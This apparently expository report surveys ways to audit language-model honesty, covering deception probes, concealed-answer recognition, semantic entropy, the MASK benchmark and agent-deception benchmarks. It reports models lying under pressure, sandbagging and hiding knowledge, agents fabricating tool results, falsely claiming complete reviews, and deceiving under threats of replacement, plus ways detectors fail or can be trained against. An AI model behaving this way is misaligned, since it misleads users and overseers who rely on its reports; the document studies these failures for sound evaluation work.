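It is debatable whether a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat. von Klinski and colleagues count it as a lie because it contradicts what the model consistently says as an assistant. But the result is bad for the probe on either view, because its AUROC should have been close to 1 if it had tracked the assistant's beliefs and close to 0 if it had tracked the character's.

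Better training examples can remove some of these problems. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts, including cases where the prompt ordered the model to give the wrong answer, so that true answers were not always the obedient ones. On Llama, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.976 when true and false answers shared a character's prompt. It also scored perfectly on the formatting test and two others, but those scores are less impressive because the researchers designed the training examples to remove the problems those tests measure.

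Passing such tests doesn't prove that a probe detects dishonesty. Cooney and colleagues developed a different probe, which reads a model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?" On Google's Gemma 4 31B, this probe did almost perfectly on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' special tests, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when the answers shared a character's prompt. Presumably it was picking up some other signal that nobody had thought to test for. A certificate based on a probe would carry the same risk, which its stated error rate would not reflect.

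### One deception signal or several

A general certificate would be much easier to support if all lies had something in common inside the model. Natarajan and colleagues looked for this by training 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, and the layer and tokens the probes read. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. Two auditors could therefore use the same method but word their instructions differently, and reach different conclusions about the same model.

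They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and trained a probe for each. Across ten test sets, the probe trained with the original instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which they selected on separate examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 probes for each test set raised the mean to 0.797, but they made this choice after seeing the results. An auditor who had to choose in advance should expect a lower score.

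The largest gain was on questions from MASK, a benchmark that records what a model believes before pressuring it to lie. The original instructions gave an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than chance. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697, which is still far too low to certify a model's honesty.

Natarajan and colleagues generated new examples of each type of deception to test whether an auditor could choose the right probe in advance. The probe trained for a given type beat the original probe on 12 of the 16 types, but was among the best three on only eight. Several probes did well on types they weren't trained for, and the scores of the probes for evasion, exaggeration and forgery rose and fell together. The researchers conclude that the probes partly detect a shared intention to deceive, so the evidence supports neither one universal signal nor 16 separate ones.

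*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) could reconcile these findings by proposing that a model has some directions that track truth across many subjects and others that work only in a narrow area. The evidence comes from probes for five kinds of truth, including logical, ethical and fictional truth, and for several kinds of lying. A measure of similarity between two probes' directions predicted how well a probe trained on one kind would work on another, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

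An auditor could in principle use this measure to work out which lies a probe would miss, but she would first need a probe for those other lies, and therefore labelled examples of them. Al Zami and colleagues found a similar measure useful in their experiments too, but less accurate, with an R² of 0.67.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also reports that post-training, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, moves sycophantic lying further from other types of truth. Sycophantic lying means telling users what they want to hear, as the flatterer in the supplier example does. A probe trained on ordinary facts may therefore be particularly likely to miss the lies that most concern the buyer.

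Al Zami and colleagues tried to find a more general signal without using labelled lies. They had models play deceptive and honest characters, such as a cover-up operator and a fact checker, and subtracted the average activations for the honest characters from those for the deceptive ones. On Llama 3.3 70B, the resulting direction had a mean AUROC of 0.899 across five kinds of lie, compared with 0.778 for a probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions at the same layer. On Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, its mean was 0.441. Getting Qwen to play the roles more convincingly did not solve the problem.

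Even on Llama, the direction seems to have responded partly to wording. When Al Zami and colleagues tested it only on lies and honest answers that used the same sentence, "I do not know the answer", its AUROC was 0.721. They also tried 1,000 random directions, and some did better. At least for this type of lie, there is little reason to think the direction tracked dishonesty itself.

### Reading the answer a model recognises

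An auditor can compare the answer a model represents internally as correct with the answer it gives, instead of looking for signs of deception. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique called the Concealed Information Test. An examiner shows a suspect a true detail of the crime, such as the stolen necklace, among plausible decoys. A guilty suspect who recognises the necklace should react more strongly to it than to the decoys.

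Dingeto's method, the Probe of Internal Recognition, uses multiple-choice questions. It first needs a set K of questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each question q and option j, Dingeto records the activations at the last token of the option, x(q, j). The method then takes the activations for the correct option c, subtracts the average for the wrong options (the distractors), and averages the result over all the questions:

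w = average over q in K of [x(q, c) − average over j ≠ c of x(q, j)]

For a new question q, each option j gets the score r(j) = x(q, j) · w, and the highest-scoring option counts as the one the model recognises as correct. As few as ten questions with known answers were enough to find a useful direction w on Gemma 2 9B.

For the supplier report, the options might be no late deliveries, one, three and seven. If the model wrote "none" but "three" had the highest score, the auditor would have evidence that it was hiding something. Dingeto measures this as the highest score minus the score of the option the model gave. But the experiments used general knowledge and exam questions, so it is unclear how well the method works for facts a model has just read in its prompt.

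Dingeto told eight models from five families to hide answers they knew. A method that reads the models' internal states identified the hidden answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. Chance is 0.25 because most questions have four options. On questions the models couldn't answer even when trying, the method's balanced accuracy was only 0.28 to 0.40, so it was not just picking the option that looked most plausible.

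Dingeto also checked whether the method was only reading the model's output. When a model lies on a two-option question, the right answer is always the one it didn't give. A simple probe used this to reach 0.985 on such questions, but it fell to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on hidden ones. The Probe of Internal Recognition passed the same test.

Dingeto also added the direction w to Gemma's activations at a wrong option, and Gemma then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. This is some evidence that Gemma uses the signal when choosing an answer, which is one of Levinstein and Herrmann's conditions for an internal pattern to count as a representation.

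The method can also distinguish an answer the model is hiding from one it no longer has. This matters for honesty because "I don't know" is a lie only if the model is hiding the answer. On a model that Dingeto trained to do badly on purpose, the method recovered 85% of the hidden answers. After Dingeto used unlearning, a kind of training intended to remove knowledge, recognition fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions the model had never been able to answer.

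Al Zami and colleagues studied the same distinction by comparing questions instead of options. They contrasted 60 questions that a model could answer with 60 that nobody could, and inserted the same denial of knowledge after each. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on Llama and Mistral, only narrowly on Qwen, and not on Gemma, where they had just 34 lies to test. As they acknowledge, the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so the direction may reflect some other difference between the questions.

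### Comparison with evidence from outputs

Internal access helps most when a model's outputs reveal little. Dingeto told Gemma 2 9B to hide what it knew and sorted its wrong answers by how confidently it gave them. A detector that used only the model's output probabilities had an AUROC of 0.99 for the least confident wrong answers, but only 0.68 for the most confident, which looked much like honest answers. A detector that read the model's internal states stayed near 0.95 at all confidence levels. These results cover only one model and one form of concealment.

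The gap was smaller on models trained to hide their knowledge. Dingeto tested whether each detector could tell hidden answers from answers the model didn't know:

| Model organism | Internal reading (AUROC) | Output-based detector (AUROC) | Both together (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly only after a trigger | 0.718 | 0.645 | Not reported |
| Answers correctly only with a password | 0.892 | 0.845 | 0.929 |
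| Trained to fail by a method called circuit breaking | 0.848 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

The output-based detector did slightly better on the circuit-broken model, but Dingeto treats the result as a tie. That model and the password-locked one gave their wrong answers with low confidence, so the concealment was detectable from their outputs. Still, combining the two detectors worked better than either alone, so the activations contained some information that the output probabilities lacked.

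Full access would not make this method a general test of honesty. The method needs a list of possible answers, and most sentences in a report don't come with one. Dingeto can construct a list from a model's own repeated answers, but the resulting detector had an AUROC of only 0.776 on trivia questions. Comparing the recognised answer with the model's output also requires an earlier version of the same model, from before anyone trained it to hide things or removed its knowledge. A provider could supply one, but may not know which version is early enough. As with other probes, a developer can defeat the method by training a model against it.

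The comparison also makes outside auditors look better equipped than many are. Dingeto calls the output-based detector black-box, but it relies on the probabilities of the possible answers, which requires grey-box access under the definitions used here. OpenAI doesn't return token probabilities for GPT-6 Astra, so an ordinary customer would have to estimate the model's confidence another way, such as by asking the same question many times.

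## Repeated sampling and divergence between answers

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so an auditor who asks the same question several times may get different answers. The term "sampling divergence" covers two measures she can use. Dispersion is how much the answers to a single prompt vary, which gives some idea of the model's confidence. Divergence between conditions is how much the answers to two prompts differ, for example a neutral question about the supplier and one with a hint that the client wants a clean report. Researchers have mostly used both measures to find errors rather than lies.

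### Checking an answer against other samples

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) was an early test of using dispersion between answers to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up and presents as fact. The researchers expected a model's accounts of a person to mostly agree if it had information about that person, and invented details to vary. They had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia and labelled the 1,908 sentences by hand. About 73% were at least partly false.

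For each GPT-3 passage, Manakul and colleagues drew 20 more at a temperature of 1.0. In the best version of the method, a second language model checks whether each sample supports each sentence in the original passage. Each sentence's score is roughly the share of samples that don't support it. On a measure where random guessing scores 0.73 and perfect detection scores 1, this method scored 0.93. The best method based on GPT-3's own token probabilities, which requires grey-box access, scored 0.88. Substituting token probabilities from an open model, LLaMA, gave 0.81 at best.

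A model can express the same answer in many ways, so counting different wordings exaggerates its uncertainty. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group answers by meaning first. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. Semantic entropy is then

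H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c. The full method estimates p(c) from token probabilities. For closed models, Farquhar and colleagues use the share of sampled answers in each group instead, which works about as well.

Semantic entropy, calculated from ten answers to each question, had a mean AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for a version that ignored meaning. AUROC here measures how well the method separates wrong answers from right ones, not lies from honest answers.

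Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked which protein a cancer drug targets may name the right variant on one attempt and the wrong one on the next. They say the method doesn't address lies, misconceptions learned from training data, or systematic errors of reasoning. They also withheld the reference passages that came with some of their questions, because the models made too few mistakes when given them. The buyer's model has access to the delivery records, so these results may not apply to her case.

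### Ten answers to the same question

Suppose the records list three late deliveries, and an auditor asks each of four models ten times how many there were. The table shows the answers she might get.

| What the model believes and does | Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Believes there were three and says so | "Three" ten times | 0 |
| Has no settled belief and guesses | "Three" 4 times, "none" 3, "one" 2, "seven" 1 | 1.28 nats |
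| Believes there were three but tells a rehearsed lie | "None" ten times | 0 |
| Misreads the records and believes there were none | "None" ten times | 0 |

For the guesser, the result is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.28 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The other three models each have only one group, so p(c) is 1 and the result is 0, because ln 1 is 0.

Semantic entropy therefore picks out the guesser but can't separate knowledge from a stable lie or a stable error. More samples wouldn't help, because all three models would keep giving the same answer. Checking the records would rule out the truthful model but wouldn't separate the liar from the misreader.

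*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats. The researchers drew 15 random answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's default answer. Across four open models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost by definition, since the self-consistent errors were selected for having no variation in meaning. Some scores fall below chance (0.5) because some correct answers vary, which makes them look less reliable than the repeated errors.

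In one study, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If that continues, measuring dispersion will detect a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

Common misconceptions produce the same problem. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. Models also give false answers to questions whose correct answers they know. *HACK* (2025) found that between 9% and 43% of these false answers came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that some of these high-certainty errors recur across different settings. If an auditor sees such an error ten times, it could equally be a rehearsed lie or a systematic fault in how the model retrieves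 what it knows.

### Do lies vary more than honest answers?

Dispersion could still help if lying usually made a model less certain, but the evidence that it does is poor. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) compared the entropy of honest and deceptive responses in models of several sizes. The average difference ranged from almost one standard deviation in one direction to about half of one in the other, with no consistent pattern. The paper measured entropy in the models' internal layers rather than across repeated answers, so this is only indirect evidence about sampling. But Dingeto's output-based detector also did much worse when models concealed answers confidently.

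A model's lies may vary more between conversations when it has to invent more. If the model lies in response to a hint that the client wants a clean report, the obvious lie is "none", which it can repeat every time. If the auditor instead asks why a delivery was late and the model makes up an excuse, it may blame a storm in one conversation and a strike in the next, because separate API calls share no memory unless the auditor supplies it. However, a model honestly trying to work out the cause from incomplete records might give the same mixture of answers.

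High dispersion can still count against a certificate. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* interprets incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model has no stable belief about it. If so, the guesser in the table believes neither that "seven" is right nor that it is false. Its answer is therefore not a lie, but it isn't honest either, because the model should have said that it didn't know. An auditor who finds many such guesses stated as fact has a reason to withhold a certificate.

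### Results on newer models

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods on four models, including OpenAI's closed GPT-5-mini. With five samples per question, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.75 on GPT-5-mini across three sets of open-ended questions. SelfCheckGPT did slightly better, at 0.72 to 0.79. These scores are high enough to help a user decide which answers to check, but too low for certification with a low error rate.

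Training may be part of the reason. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) found that post-training makes a model's answers much more alike. On many questions, every sampled answer had the same meaning, so semantic entropy was zero whether the answer was right or wrong. Changing the temperature, the number of samples or the method of grouping didn't solve this. In one comparison, a common form of this training preserved 66% of the model's uncertainty about individual tokens, while the variety of whole answers collapsed. Token probabilities may contain information that repeated answers don't, which makes OpenAI's decision to withhold them for GPT-6 Astra a bigger obstacle for auditors.

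Models that reason before answering raise a further difficulty. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. They scored each question by the share of samples that agreed with the most common answer, and compared this with simply asking the model how confident it was:

| Method | Mathematics (AUROC) | Other sciences (AUROC) | Humanities (AUROC) |
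|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Both combined, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Del and colleagues point out that a reasoning model may consider and discard several candidate answers before it responds, so a single sample may already reflect uncertainty that would otherwise show only across samples. Combining the model's stated confidence with the agreement between its samples is a way to find errors that takes little compute. It is less useful for finding lies, because a model that would answer "none" when it believes "three" may also report 95% confidence.

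In long documents such as the supplier report, repeated sampling may miss false claims that follow earlier ones. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied runs of consecutive false claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the later claims in a run than on the first, and the later claims were almost four times as numerous. Chakrabarti's explanation is that once a model has written something false, it treats it as settled and continues fluently from there. If the second paragraph of the supplier report described an invented delivery, an auditor might find little dispersion in the details about that delivery in the third.

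### Comparing answers under two prompts

Divergence between conditions indicates that something in the prompt changes the answer. Suppose the auditor asks how many deliveries were late ten times neutrally and ten times with the hint about a clean report. The model says "three" nine times and "none" once when asked neutrally, but "three" once and "none" nine times when given the hint.

A standard measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P(a) and Q(a) be the shares of answer a under the two prompts, and let M(a) be the average of the two. Then

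JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(a) log₂[P(a)/M(a)] + ½ Σ Q(a) log₂[Q(a)/M(a)]

The divergence is 0 when each answer has the same share in both sets and 1 bit, the unit for logarithms to base 2, when the sets have no answer in common. In the example, M is 0.5 for both answers, so the sum for the neutral prompt is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53. The sum for the other prompt is the same, so the divergence is 0.53 bits.

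Small samples produce some divergence by chance. If ten answers split 6/4 and another ten to the same prompt split 4/6, the divergence is 0.03 bits. Fisher's exact test shows that a difference as large as 9/1 against 1/9 would arise by chance about once in a thousand times. The auditor can therefore be fairly sure the hint changed the answer.

She can't be sure why. The model may have believed "three" all along and lied to please the client. The hint may have changed its belief, for instance by leading it to treat the three late entries as clerical errors. It may have read "clean" as an instruction to ignore delays within the contract's grace period, and so answered a different question. Or it may have had no settled belief, and each prompt led it to a different guess.

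The neutral answer may even have been the lie. A model trained to look rigorous might report problems it doesn't think exist unless someone signals that it doesn't have to. The formula can't rule this out, because it gives the same 0.53 bits if the two prompts swap their answers. To treat one answer as the model's belief, the auditor needs a further reason to trust the condition that produced it more than the other. MASK, for example, repeats its neutral questions and treats an answer as the model's belief only if it is stable.

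A result of zero is also ambiguous, because the misreader and a model that lies about the supplier with or without a hint would each say "none" under both prompts. The comparison can reveal only lies that depend on what the auditor changed.

A useful control is to reword the neutral question without changing its meaning. If this moves the answers as much as the hint does, the hint has no clear effect beyond that of rewording. Some methods for finding errors already sample across rewordings. SPUQ, one of those Wang and Zhang tested, uses the original question and four rewordings. On GPT-5-mini, it beat semantic entropy on all three sets of open-ended questions. The gain may not extend to reasoning models. In *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) found that these models' answers vary little and that neither rewording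 nor stated confidence added much to plain repeated sampling.

### Other reasons for answers to vary

Temperature changes how much a model's answers vary, even when its beliefs stay the same. When each answer is a single token, a temperature of T raises each answer's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives "three" a probability of 0.8 and "none" a probability of 0.2 at a temperature of 1, the entropy is 0.50 nats. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06 and the entropy falls to 0.22. At a temperature of 2, the entropy rises to 0.64. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 and Farquhar and colleagues used 1, so an auditor can't apply a threshold from one experiment to the other.

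Ambiguous questions also make a model's answers vary. If two more deliveries arrived on the right day but after the agreed hour, a model that knows every arrival time could reasonably answer "three" or "five". Semantic entropy would make it look unsure of the facts when it is only unsure what "late" means. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate a model's lack of knowledge from variation that would remain even with full knowledge.

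Mistakes in grouping can push the score either way. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. Five answers of each kind would give an entropy of 0.69 nats, even though the answers don't conflict. Methods based on general similarity of meaning may make the opposite mistake. Wang and Zhang suggest that such methods did worse because two answers can look very similar and still disagree about a date or a quantity. For example, "The supplier made two late deliveries" and "The supplier made three late deliveries" differ by one word, but the difference might matter a great deal to the buyer.

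A small sample tends to make a model look more consistent than it is, because rare answers may not appear. If a model gives a different answer one time in twenty, ten samples will miss it about 60% of the time. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), which classifies methods of this kind, cites work by McCabe and colleagues showing that the usual estimates of semantic entropy are too low. It also cites a correction for these estimates.

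### Cost and fixed settings

Finding errors takes few samples. Manakul and colleagues found that SelfCheckGPT's scores for whole passages correlated with human judgements at 0.78 with 20 samples and 0.76 with four. Ruling out rare answers takes far more. If a model gives the same answer ten times, it could still, at 95% confidence, give a different one up to 26% of the time. Lowering that bound below 1% takes about 300 identical answers to the same question.

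At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, asking 3,000 questions ten times each would cost about $2,400 with 2,000 output tokens per answer, and asking them under two prompts would double that. Difficult questions could cost much more, because each sample from a reasoning model includes a full chain of thought. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample, and a sample of that length would cost $2.40.

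Comparing the answers adds to the computation. Each check tests whether one answer implies another. Grouping ten answers takes 18 checks if they all mean the same thing and up to 90 if they all differ, though a small model can do these with little compute. Farquhar and colleagues split long texts into separate claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample three new answers to each question. A report with 40 claims and two questions per claim would need 240 more answers, with the delivery records included in every prompt.

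A larger budget doesn't give an auditor control over the provider's settings. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) explains that these scores rely on some randomness in how the model chooses its tokens. Without the sampling controls, an auditor of GPT-6 Astra can repeat her question, but she doesn't know how much randomness the provider allows. Ten identical answers might mean that the model strongly favours one answer, or that the provider has set a low temperature. If the provider later changed the setting, the model's answers could vary more or less even though its weights had not changed.

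Comparing two prompts avoids some of this uncertainty, because the same settings presumably apply to both, but the size of the divergence still depends on those settings. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model splits 60/40 in favour of "three" under the neutral prompt and 40/60 under the hint, a divergence of 0.03 bits. If the answer is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 would raise this to 0.11 bits, and a temperature close to zero would raise it to almost 1 bit, because the model would nearly always choose the more likely answer under each prompt. A low temperature can therefore hide the model's uncertainty under a single prompt and make a slight effect of the hint look like a complete reversal. A provider could help by telling auditors which settings it uses, without revealing anything about the weights.

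## Tests against an elicited belief or a known record

If a hint changes a model's answer, an auditor still needs a reason to treat either answer as the model's belief. Grounded-honesty tests try to provide one in two ways. Some take the model's stable answer to neutral questions as its belief. Others check its statements against a record it was given, such as a document, a tool result or a log of its own actions. An auditor can run both kinds of test through an API.

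### Eliciting a belief and then applying pressure

A widely used test of the first kind is MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, describe 1,500 examples, of which they published 1,000 and held back 500. Each example concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test then has four steps:

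1. The tester gives the model a scenario in which it has a reason to misstate the proposition, such as drafting a press statement for a client whom the truth would embarrass. People wrote these pressure prompts by hand.
2. In separate conversations, the tester asks about the proposition directly, three times, with no pressure. If it is a yes-or-no matter, the tester also asks two related questions. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard for the benchmark, gives the example "Can living woolly mammoths be found in the San Diego Zoo?" A model that says no should not then say that mammoths are alive today.
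3. A second language model, the judge, reads each answer and records which version of the proposition it commits to. A phrase like "some people say" commits to neither.
4. A program compares the pressured statement with the neutral answers. If they differ, the model lied. If the pressured statement commits to nothing, the model was evasive. If the neutral answers disagree with each other, the model has no stable belief, and the program doesn't count its statement as a lie.

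The test uses the known answer only afterwards, to measure accuracy separately. A model that gives the same wrong answer about the poverty rate with and without pressure counts as honest but inaccurate.

Ren and colleagues define lying as making a statement that contradicts one's belief, intending the listener to accept it. They don't test for intent, but they tried to build it into the scenarios by choosing situations in which the model's text could plausibly deceive someone.

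To check the automated judge, the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their verdicts matched the judge's 86.4% of the time. That agreement is high enough to tell a model that lies in 60% of cases from one that lies in 25%, but far too low for a certificate with an error rate of one in a thousand, because the 13.6% disagreement is more than a hundred times that rate.

An outside auditor could run this test at modest cost. Running the 1,000 public examples on GPT-6.2 Astra would require at most 6,000 answers, which would cost about $480 at 2,000 tokens each, plus the cost of the judge.

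### When the model has no stable belief

MASK's headline score is the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie, so evading the question or having no stable belief also raises it. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in 13.1% of cases, was honest in 13.9%, and was evasive or had no stable belief in the remaining 73%, which gives it a score of 86.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was honest more often, in 47.6% of cases, but scored only 73.4%.

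In an online discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, a reader proposed counting only honest answers and lies. On that measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 64% and Llama 3.2 1B scores 51%. One of the benchmark's creators replied that a model that always evades should count as never lying, and that dropping different examples for different models might make the comparison unfair. Both measures are defensible, so a certificate should report the share of each kind of answer separately. A buyer might reject a model that evades a third of her questions, even if it never lies.

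The result also depends on how strict the consistency check is. A stricter check finds fewer beliefs, which leaves fewer statements that could count as lies. According to the blog post *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a popular software version of the test was stricter than the original about what counted as a belief until users reported the difference.

MASK also doesn't penalise a guess stated as fact if the model has no stable belief on the matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

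### MASK results, 2025 and 2026

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. With one attempt at each pressure prompt, GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases, and Grok 2 had the highest rate, at 63.0%. When the researchers repeated each prompt ten times, GPT-4o lied at least once on 63.0% of the prompts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose from 26.6% to 42.1%. A single attempt therefore misses many situations in which a model sometimes lies.

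Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lied more (−0.60 with the honesty score). Small models lied less partly because they often had no stable belief to contradict. When the researchers left those cases out, the correlation with honesty weakened, and on the ten-attempt measure it disappeared. They are confident only that honesty did not improve with scale.

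They also asked GPT-4o about its own statements, with a follow-up question meant to take it out of its role. Its replies agreed with MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of the cases that MASK had classed as honest or lying. About two thirds of those cases were lies, so calling every statement a lie would have matched the verdicts about 67% of the time. The higher agreement is evidence that MASK's labels aren't arbitrary. But GPT-4o could have answered by comparing its earlier statement with what it would say now, so the agreement doesn't show that it regarded the statement as false when it made it.

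Scores have risen since then. The later figures in the table come from the September 2025 edition of Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the 500 unpublished examples, and from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | MASK honesty score | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 55.5% | Ren and colleagues, 2025 |
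| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | Ren and colleagues, 2025 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.7% | Scale AI, September 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 55.9% | Scale AI, September 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 87.9% | Scale AI, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 95.3% | Scale AI, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.1% | *Honesty & Hallucinations*, April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.3% | *Honesty & Hallucinations*, April 2026 |
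| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.4% | *Honesty & Hallucinations*, April 2026 |

The top score on the leaderboard rose only from 96.1% in September 2025 to 96.3% in a later edition by Scale Labs. Even the top-scoring model lies in about one of every 27 answers it gives under pressure.

Some of the improvement may be an artefact of how the pressure prompts were chosen. Their writers were trying to catch seven particular models lying, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, so newer models face prompts selected for their effect on older ones. Developers have also not all improved equally. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* tested seven newer models and found that two were much more honest than the old trend predicted, but most of the others were on or below it.

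### Checking agents against what they saw

MASK mostly concerns facts a model learned in training. If the tester instead supplies a record containing the fact, she knows what information the model had and doesn't need its neutral answers to find out what is true. This method suits agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as file searches, because their tool calls and results form a record of what they did.

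Several benchmarks compare an agent's final report with some version of the facts, but only some of them bear on honesty. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied agents that said a task was complete when the environment showed that it wasn't. On tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, this happened in 45–48% of failures where only the agent could act, but in 3% in a telecom setting where the customer could act too. On AppWorld, a set of tasks for coding agents, the figure was 75.8% among runs in which the agent made an explicit claim about its status. These reports were false, but an agent that never checked the outcome might have believed its claim.

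To rule out that excuse, the tester can show the model the bad news before it reports. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gives a model a failed tool result before it writes anything, then checks whether its report claims a success. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. The agents typically guessed the results, switched to other sources without saying so, or fabricated files. Prompting them not to do this helped only a little. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) explains that older benchmarks overlooked the problem because they score the final answer, so a made-up result and a truthful report of failure get the same mark if both answers are wrong.

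Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, combine a record with a comparison between two prompts. They wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks set in 28 professional fields. Both versions of a task have the same facts, files and tools, but one adds a reason or an opening to deceive, such as a threat of replacement, a reward, weak checking or conflicting instructions. If a tool has said that a file doesn't exist and the agent says it downloaded the file, that counts as deception. The table shows how often four of the nine models deceived:

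| Model | Reporting on tools, neutral | Reporting on tools, induced | Long tasks, neutral | Long tasks, induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2% | 36.8% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% | 54.8% | 3.1% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% | 36.0% | 58.3% | 83.3% |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 4.9% | 27.1% | 33.1% | 94.0% |

On long tasks, Grok 4.5 had the second-lowest rate of the nine models under neutral conditions and the highest under induced conditions. A certificate based on the neutral versions would have ranked it among the most honest.

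Agents also misreport their work when nobody pressures them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files, for instance to find security faults in a billing service. They ran most of the models 20 times on each of five tasks and made sure all the files fit in each model's context. In the prompts, they asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review. They counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line unique to that file.

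In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. It claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those runs, didn't mention the unread files in 27.5%, and disclosed them in only 19.6%. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

These agents had the evidence of what they had read, but it may have been many thousands of words back in the conversation, and they may have lost track of it. Smyth and colleagues pool what an agent and its subagents read, but they still count an agent as overclaiming if it honestly repeats a subagent's false claim to have read everything.

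### A log with three failures

Suppose an agent has run some software tests, and the log in its context shows three failures. An auditor makes 20 copies of the conversation up to that point. In ten of them she asks, "How many tests failed?", and the model answers "3" every time. In the other ten she tells it to write a status report for an impatient manager who wants to release the software today. The model reports 0 failures in seven of these copies and 3 failures in the rest.

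She uses fresh copies so that neither task influences the other. If she had asked the neutral question first in the same conversation, the model's answer would have been in its context when it wrote the report.

The model extracted the number from the same log ten times out of ten, so the information was available to it. Seven of its ten reports contradict that number. If both prompts were equally likely to produce a "0", a split this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand by Fisher's exact test, so chance is a poor explanation. This sample gives only a rough estimate of how often the model would write "0" in such reports, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 93%.

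The auditor can't conclude that the model represented "0" as false when it wrote it, because the copies that wrote "0" never answered the neutral question. Those copies may have concentrated on tone and layout and never consulted the log, or they may have counted only failures that would block a release. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports for looking complete whether or not the work is complete. A model trained this way might write "0 failures" out of habit, without considering whether it is true.

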